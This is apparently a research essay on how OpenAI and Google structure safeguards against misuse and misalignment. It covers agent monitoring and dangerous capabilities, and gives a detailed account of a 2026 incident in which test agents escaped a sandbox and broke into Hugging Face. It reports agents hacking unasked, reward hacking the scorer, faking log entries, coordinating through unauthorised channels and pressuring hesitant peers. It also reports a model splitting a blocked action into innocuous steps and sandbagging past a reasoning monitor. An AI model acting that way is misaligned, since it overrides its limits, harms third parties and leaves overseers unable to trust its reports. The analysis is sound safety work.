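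The upload did little harm. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in new records. Still, a sandbox that had held earlier models failed because this model was more persistent. Developers can't assume that containment will keep working as models improve, especially when they get better at hacking.

### How OpenAI and Google divide the safeguards

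Appendix C of the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's most explicit attempt to sort safeguards by threat. For every plausible known way that a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI wants to be able to support at least one of a set of claims. It has three for malicious users:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company catches or stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale.
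- **Trust-based access:** the people with access won't use the model to cause the harm.

It has another five for a misaligned model:

- **Lack of autonomous capability:** the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- **Value alignment:** the model avoids harmful actions in new situations, even without instructions.
- **Instruction alignment:** the model follows instructions that rule out the harm, even when they are vague.
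- **Reliable oversight:** people or other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them.
- **System architecture:** the model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

Only the last two claims describe safeguards outside the model. The two alignment claims are about how the model tends to behave, and recent evidence for them is mixed. In the UK replays, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 appeared to have partial instruction alignment but little value alignment.

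OpenAI's remark, mentioned earlier, that some safeguards against malicious users also limit a misaligned model applies to robustness and usage monitoring but not to trust-based access. Robustness includes refusal training, which may or may not affect what an agent does unasked, and unlearning, which if successful would deny dangerous knowledge to the agent as well as the user. OpenAI lists unlearning and data filtering only under robustness, so this general remark is its only indication that they also limit a misaligned model.

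OpenAI also describes how it might test these claims. For example, it could test oversight by training an agent to be as adversarial as possible and checking whether the monitors catch it. This is a demanding test because it doesn't rely on the agent behaving well. But OpenAI presents its safeguards as examples and says many need more research. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

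This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's later documents have added to it without replacing it. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a more thorough revision after the Hugging Face break-in. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for its new training practices was still in progress. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce this kind of safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

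Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, makes a similar division. Against misuse, it lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixing jailbreaks. Against misalignment and the risks of automated AI research, it lists limiting what the model can access, monitoring and escalation, auditing and alignment training. It adds these to its measures against large-scale misuse, so there is some overlap between the two groups here too.

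Google classes hacking only as a misuse risk and sets its threshold by how much a model would help an attacker. Better hacking skill wouldn't by itself lead Google to assess a model for misalignment. That assessment depends on the model's stealth and situational awareness, or on its effect on AI research. But at OpenAI, hacking skill alone can trigger the requirement for safeguards against misalignment.

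A model that is very good at hacking may also be aware and stealthy enough to cross Google's other threshold. But the Claude models that broke into real systems in Anthropic's tests were reckless and didn't try to hide. A model can do that kind of damage without being stealthy, so OpenAI's approach seems better suited to it.

When Google assesses misuse, it may also consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. If one does, a criminal could use that model instead, so releasing Google's would add less risk. This factor isn't on Google's list for misalignment, and it shouldn't be, because a competitor's weak safeguards don't make Google's model less likely to act badly.

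### Where the safeguards are missing

A model on a public API usually has several of these protections, but it may have far fewer inside the company that built it. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with the risk of its own staff misusing models at the capability levels it has defined. That may be right, but a background check on an engineer doesn't address the risk that an agent the engineer leaves running overnight will cause harm on its own.

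In capability tests, developers switch off safeguards that would hide what a model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI says the models that compromised Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. Anthropic had also left its classifiers off in the tests that led to its own incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model may not even have finished its safety training when it is tested. A hacking test can therefore combine a new and very capable model with few restraints and an instruction to attack something. Restricted permissions and review of the model's actions have to make up for the missing safeguards and training.

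In August 2026, OpenAI said that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on models in internal use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. In March, the company had said that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents was outside its monitoring, as reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand. Both statements can be true because the March figure was only about coding agents, but a reader in March could easily have thought that OpenAI was monitoring nearly everything.

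OpenAI has since closed much of this gap. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research-cluster work in which models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restarted each type of work once it met stricter rules. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The new rules require stronger sandboxes, and network controls that a single compromised component shouldn't be able to defeat.

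On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, and treated robustness against abuse separately from alignment and monitoring. By November, OpenAI was describing a pre-release approach that emphasized containment during research and close monitoring during internal use.

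### Monitoring agents that run for days

A monitor for agents can draw on more evidence than a classifier that checks a single answer. OpenAI's system for coding agents could read the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning, the tools it used and the results, and it passed only suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how often the system missed bad behaviour in real use. Miss rates are generally hard to measure because nobody reviews the cases a monitor misses.

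The internal model that uploaded its speedrun results also exposed a weakness in checking actions one at a time. In another task, it found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got around the scanner in a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. It stated this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

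OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole task. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

This arrangement works well when the model is the threat, because an honest user will want to stop the model. It would be useless against a malicious user, who could tell the model to carry on. Most of the safeguards above are weaker against a misaligned model than against a malicious user. A developer that faces both threats would need to send some alerts to its own staff as well.

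To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees, with no good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out.

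These results are encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had led it to build them. The model may not have repeated its misbehaviour in every replay. OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, though it could have missed some.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, warns that a company that keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI answers that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so it has to learn from limited use under close monitoring. The warning seems right for models that could do serious damage the first time something goes wrong. But learning from experience worked reasonably well for the failures OpenAI describes, which it caught and could mostly undo.

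In August, OpenAI described a broader system with several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By late October it had four automated layers followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their behavior. If training punished a model whenever a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid getting caught.

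Monitoring can also be too slow to stop an attack. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something suspicious. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. In the worst case, an agent could carry on for about an hour, which is roughly how long Claude's malicious package was available. To prevent an attack like that, a monitor would have to check risky commands before they run, which would also slow down a lot of legitimate work.

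Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three loss-of-control tiers, which it calls exploratory. In the highest, a model is so stealthy that monitoring its actions and reasoning could not reliably rule out that it was evading human control. A clean monitoring record for such a model would offer little reassurance, so developers would have to rely much more on what the model could access and do.

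## Which dangerous capabilities a misaligned model could use without human help

A person who wants to misuse a model usually has some money, a place to work and the ability to do physical tasks, but lacks expertise. A misaligned model may have more expertise than many specialists, but it can't do physical tasks such as lab work itself. Developers may therefore need to rank the same capabilities differently depending on whether they are worried about people or about the model.

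*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the point where a harm becomes feasible to a gate. AI can supply missing resources, such as code, plans or advice. A model acting alone would start with those but lack others, including equipment, money, physical labor, willing helpers and enough time before anyone notices.

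### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities. It covers harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Capability | High | Safeguards required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
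| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release; protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
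| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

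The difference between biology and cybersecurity comes partly from how OpenAI defines High capability. In biology, it means that a model can help a novice, which implies that a person does the work. In cybersecurity, it means that a model can automate the attack, so the model can carry it out with or without a criminal directing it.

### Cyberattacks

To attack a system over a network, a model needs a computer and a connection, and developers give both to many agents for ordinary work. It doesn't need much money, because someone else pays for the computing.

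OpenAI tested how well Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system without human guidance. OpenAI's experts supervised the model but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, though on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to control of the operating system within 12 hours.

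Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but never defeated a fully hardened target.

A misaligned model could also attack the software in sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether models can break 22 programs similar to those in its internal systems, such as ones that run code or filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs because further layers of containment surround them. But those layers are software too, so they may also become easier to break as models improve.

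A model may also be able to avoid detection without hacking anything. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Monitors that also see a model's actions do better in some settings. One caught every successful attack when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target.

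OpenAI told the model to attack or hide in all these tests, so the tests measure capability. Astra seems less prone to attack than Sol, at least in OpenAI's own tests. In one modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But Järviniemi and colleagues saw Astra try to deliver malicious code to an outsider in about a third of their simulated challenges, so its restraint may depend heavily on the situation.

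Hacking could also help a model get what it needs for other kinds of harm. A model that can break into accounts might be able to steal money, use somebody's identity or take over machines.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment, hands-on skill and a lot of time. Models already have much of the relevant knowledge. Astra scored 56% on a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, while human experts averaged 22%.

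Knowledge does not guarantee success in a laboratory. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for producing a virus than people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps. Newer models may help more, but these participants could do the physical work themselves, and they had a laboratory and a model that was trying to help them. A misaligned model acting without human help would have to find a laboratory and a way to do the physical work.

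#### Automated laboratories

A model could in principle do laboratory work without human hands by controlling robots. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid and joins pieces of DNA. Human experts scored 20% on average, and two of the models got perfect scores.

The researchers also tried this with a real robot, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. The model wrote working code in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly. A human assistant told the model where the ingredients were, ran its code and passed back any error messages. The DNA and reagents were standard laboratory supplies. The model therefore had little difficulty writing the code, but it still needed someone to set up and operate the robot.

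Models rarely refused the robot task, though several refused most or all of a separate task that involved getting past the checks DNA sellers run on orders. The rare refusals on the robot task make sense because joining DNA is routine work in thousands of laboratories. Refusal training is therefore unlikely to interrupt an agent at this step, whatever the agent is trying to make.

The largest demonstration so far connected GPT-5 to a "cloud laboratory", where customers run experiments remotely through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the model to find a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. Over six months, GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 mixtures, robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them, and the model used each round of results to plan the next. It reduced the cost by 40% compared with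 the best published method.

People still did a lot of the practical work in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), including preparing the ingredients and loading them into the machines. When the results varied too much, they changed some of the stock solutions and tested the new ones by hand. GPT-5 suggested extra ingredients, but people had to buy them, and they couldn't find most of the enzymes it suggested. Software also checked every design against a fixed format and a list of permitted ingredients, so the model could run only one type of experiment. The paper acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and covered a single protein.

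More recent systems have similar limits. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. People built it, prepared its reagents, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations didn't involve living cells. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to step in. The title suggests that some of that help is remote. A model could probably learn to do remote repairs long before anyone automates restocking.

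A model would also need access to a suitable laboratory. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that cloud laboratories are much rarer than some warnings suggest, and that exaggerating the risk could alienate biosecurity's allies. But a few could be enough if they accept orders from anywhere. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't deal with this. It mentions proposals for cloud laboratories to check who their customers are and form a security consortium, as commercial DNA makers have done.

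Such checks would have to work against customers that aren't human. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) examined whether specialised biology software could block AI agents. The safeguards were ineffective, largely because several frontier models hid or lied about being AI systems. A laboratory that asks for a registered company, a verified bank account and a delivery address would be harder to fool than software, but a model that had taken over a real customer's account might already have all three.

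#### Hired or deceived people

A model that can't use a robot might get a person to do the work. There is little direct evidence about this, although models have tried to manipulate people in other settings. In the UK incident, Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. It couldn't even get the money for a phone number in the incident involving the malicious package.

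Untrained helpers might not be much use, given the results of the 153-person trial. A professional laboratory would have the skills, but its staff might ask what they were making, and a company selling DNA might reject the order. Each additional person involved makes it more likely that someone becomes suspicious. A cyberattack may be over before anyone has read the first alert, but this project would take weeks or months, which would give the developer's monitors time to notice messages and purchases that no user had asked for.

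These barriers could weaken. CSIS notes that the US government's updated rules for screening DNA orders are more than a year late. Models are also getting better at the parts of the work that need only a computer. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can begin to use specialised design software. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) discusses another RAND report, on agents designing DNA that small machines can make in the user's own laboratory.

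The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that agents may soon be able to coordinate much longer biological projects, including planning experiments and interpreting data. CSIS thinks it is hard to argue that rogue agents will soon be able to manufacture biological weapons. These views are compatible, because a model could coordinate nearly all of a project and still need someone in the laboratory to finish it. For now, the physical work seems to be a bigger obstacle for a misaligned model than the knowledge.

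### Persuasion and AI research

Persuasion could help a model find the people it needs. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and many of them seemed to need a response from society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disagrees, arguing that OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a research subject. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework does have risk levels for harmful manipulation.

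OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for human misuse than for misaligned models. CSIS observes that someone who generates propaganda still needs an audience. A misaligned model might need to persuade only one technician to run an experiment, or one engineer to approve a change to its permissions, and it may already be talking to that engineer every day.

AI research is a much greater misalignment risk than misuse risk. An outsider who wants to build a dangerous model needs a great deal of computing power as well as a capable assistant. An agent doing research inside an AI company is given computing power and access to the code for its work. It could plant a weakness in the software meant to contain it, which OpenAI lists as an example of undermining safeguards. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in tests, the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors.

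At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI nevertheless requires only security controls, not protection against misalignment, even though the threshold describes a model working alongside every researcher in the company. This is harder to justify than the gap in biology, because such a model would already have most of what it needed. Astra is still below the threshold, although it solved 78% of a set of bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

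### Is it reasonable to treat biology and hacking differently?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for making cybersecurity the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. For models at the High level, there is a good case for starting with cybersecurity. A misaligned model can use its hacking skill immediately, and could use it to disable the safeguards against other dangers. Protecting against hacking also stops a model from gaining access to a laboratory by stealing money or a customer's account.

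The weakness of this approach is that a model's biological threat depends partly on things outside the model. Suppose a developer releases a model that can plan every step of making a pathogen, but no laboratory available to it could carry out those steps. If somebody later opens a fully automated laboratory, the model could meet the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition without any change to its weights. OpenAI's examples of reasons for a new assessment are mostly changes to its own models and how it offers them. OpenAI could still restrict or withdraw an API model, but only if it was tracking what laboratories could do.

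OpenAI doesn't yet seem to be testing whether a model with the right equipment could run the whole process of making a pathogen. In its four current tests for Critical biological capability, models make predictions such as how a mutation will change a protein. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical. The tests are relevant to designing a new pathogen, but the definition of Critical also covers making a regulated one that already exists, which wouldn't require a new design. Astra's low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it could run the whole process. The better evidence is that no laboratory described so far works without people. OpenAI names laboratory automation as one of the main bottlenecks it wants to monitor, and says it is expanding its tests.

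The framework also lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a subject for further research. One potential response it gives would be a better rule: requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High or Critical in any of the three categories, including biology. Astra's 29 hours of unguided work on the browser suggest that models are at least close to long-range autonomy in hacking.

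The different treatment of biology may not matter much for Astra itself. OpenAI monitors nearly all of the model's tool use for signs of misalignment, whatever the subject, so the monitor might flag an agent ordering DNA that its user hadn't asked for. This difference would matter more for a specialised biology model that was poor at hacking. Such a model could reach High in biology without triggering any requirement for protection against misalignment, and then be deployed in the kind of automated laboratory that would make it dangerous.

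Removing a capability would affect the risk from human misuse and the risk from a misaligned model by different amounts in each domain, even if the model couldn't work out the missing knowledge again.

| Domain | What a model needs besides knowledge | How much human misuse depends on the model's capability | How much harm by a misaligned model depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A computer and a network connection | A lot for unskilled attackers, less for experts | Almost entirely, since agents often have the rest |
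| Biological weapons | Materials, a laboratory, skilled hands and months of work | A lot for novices, less for trained scientists | It is necessary, but physical access is the tighter limit for now |
| AI research | Computing power and access to code | Less, because few outsiders have the computing power | A lot inside an AI company, where agents may have both |
| Persuasion | Contact with the right people | Moderately, because people can write propaganda but need an audience | Moderately by itself, more if the model needs accomplices |
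| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium, specialised facilities and a large organisation | Little for individuals, somewhat more for states with nuclear programmes | Very little, because the model would lack nearly everything else |

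## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hacking is the dangerous capability discussed so far that a misaligned model could most easily use without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were running "with reduced cyber refusals" and without the classifiers it uses for customers, because the test was meant to measure their maximum hacking ability.

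OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had sent each other. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making a number of errors.

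### Warning signs in May and June

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May, when the agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

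The spreadsheet task is a real counterpart to the sales report example. The request was harmless, but the agent attempted an attack because it was missing some files. These models were still in training, and a finished model might behave better.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and using the package server as a message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

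### The break-in

In ExploitGym, a model must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended each to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July, an agent found that it could create folders on the rebuilt server. Some hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask for help, and other agents replied the same way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

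On 9 July, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server and reached the internet. The next day, another agent found working Hugging Face login tokens exposed online and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, then found a way to run commands on them. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of taking control of their first server, they had administrator-level access across several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 700 agents took part.

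A large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because something unrelated ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents in other test runs had gained administrator access to a group of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. This set off an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

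### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers, which was only part of the motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw.

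In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the researchers had little time to check its work, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the generated flags, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

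Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked commands or results, all of which seem to be small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless those logs and transcripts are different records.

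The agents' written reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automated scorer, and rarely about deceiving people. That looks more like cheating on an exam than secretly plotting against the developer. But a model that was plotting against its developer could use the same techniques.

### Agents that objected

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That gave them less of an excuse than the Claude models in Anthropic's tests, which had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation.

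Others refused to join the hundreds of agents breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another agent kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested sending a dataset's owner a polite email from a hijacked system, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent gave it up.

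Such restraint was rare, as more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part. These agents weren't typical of all those OpenAI was running, since most of the tens of thousands never joined the board. Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The second agent pressed a hesitant model to do something harmful, as a malicious user does in ordinary misuse. No person was involved, so an identity check or an account ban would have been useless. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

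### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI blames four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no feature for this. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time directly. Rewarding such behaviour makes it more likely in future, and OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the internal model's training runs.

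The hardest tasks seem to have caused most of the trouble. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators think that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, which helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when a task can't be solved.

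OpenAI thinks the message board grew out of training in which agents work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool had learned to communicate through other channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This explanation is plausible, and the training examples support it. But it rests on OpenAI's own review of its records, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It also explains only the agents' propensity to attack. They succeeded because they could find and exploit flaws that nobody had known about.

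### Whether the usual safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI later examined what its normal safeguards would have done. These included a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before any task.

| Safeguard | During the incident | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cyber requests | Off | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe |
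| Production harness and system prompt | Lighter, more generic prompts instead | The propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Not in use | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Did not cover these tests | The current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

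The classifiers would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself, because ExploitGym asks for a cyberattack. OpenAI's finding is weaker evidence about whether classifiers would stop an agent that starts hacking during an unrelated task, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Classifiers could catch that agent if they checked its commands, but the finding is about answers to a hacking test.

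The hundredfold drop matters more for a misaligned model. The agents still had a hacking task, but the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The drop fits the replays of the UK incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked far less often after researchers told it not to. In both cases, the models could still hack but did so much less when their instructions set limits.

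There are several reasons to be cautious about this number. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the propensity "can" fall this far, without giving the rates behind the comparison. It attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. It had also stopped all use of the internal model by 25 July, so it may have tested other models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge why the production version worked better. The original instructions did say to use only the intended flaw, but the agents seem to have treated this as a scoring rule to get around.

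Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when so many agents are running. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents could not have shared nearly as many discoveries or encouraged each other as much. But a single agent found both the Hugging Face tokens and the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers.

The automatic reviewer is a second model that checks actions requiring special permission before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI tested it on records of what the agents had already done. In a live run, a blocked agent might have stopped or tried something the reviewer would miss. These agents were persistent, and the one that escaped on 9 July did so after network controls had blocked its first attempt.

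Monitoring would probably have worked well here because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It could work less well on a model that can hide its intentions, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when OpenAI told it to. Staff would also have had to stop the test when alerted. On 27 June, they received an alert about the same kind of activity and let the test continue.

The independent investigators didn't examine how effective the safeguards would have been. But the four checks cover different points in the attack, and together they would probably have prevented or considerably limited this incident. That is good evidence for controlling how a model uses a dangerous capability, at least in an ordinary product where the developer can leave every safeguard on.

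### Refusals and removal

The agents used a capability they had retained from training, and no human directed them to use it against Hugging Face. This happened even though outsiders had no access to the internal model or its weights. A misaligned API model would be dangerous under these same conditions.

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals, so the incident doesn't show that refusals fail. A model with its full refusals might have turned down the hacking task at the start. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with almost any request, so some safety training had presumably remained. It didn't stop most of the agents on the board, but nobody ran the same agents with their normal refusals to see whether fewer would have joined the attack. The agents that broke out during ordinary training tasks in May are more relevant to the question,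 because no one had asked them for anything harmful. However, OpenAI doesn't report how much refusal training they had received by then.

OpenAI could not remove the hacking skill for the July test, because the test was meant to measure it. A developer that did remove the skill would need a similar test, with refusals reduced, to check that it was gone. If the removal had failed, the test would be about as dangerous as OpenAI's, so the developer would still need a strong sandbox and close monitoring.

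Removal would also have prevented only part of what the agents did. Without the ability to find and exploit new flaws, they probably couldn't have escaped the sandbox in July or taken over Hugging Face's servers. But they didn't need that ability to set up the message board, because they used permissions they already had. In May, an agent with permitted internet access found somebody's exposed Hugging Face token and used it to look for a missing file. Any competent web-browsing agent could do that, and a developer could hardly remove the ability to search the web and log in to a website. To prevent this kind of behaviour, developers have to restrict access or rely on the model's own restraint.

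### OpenAI's response

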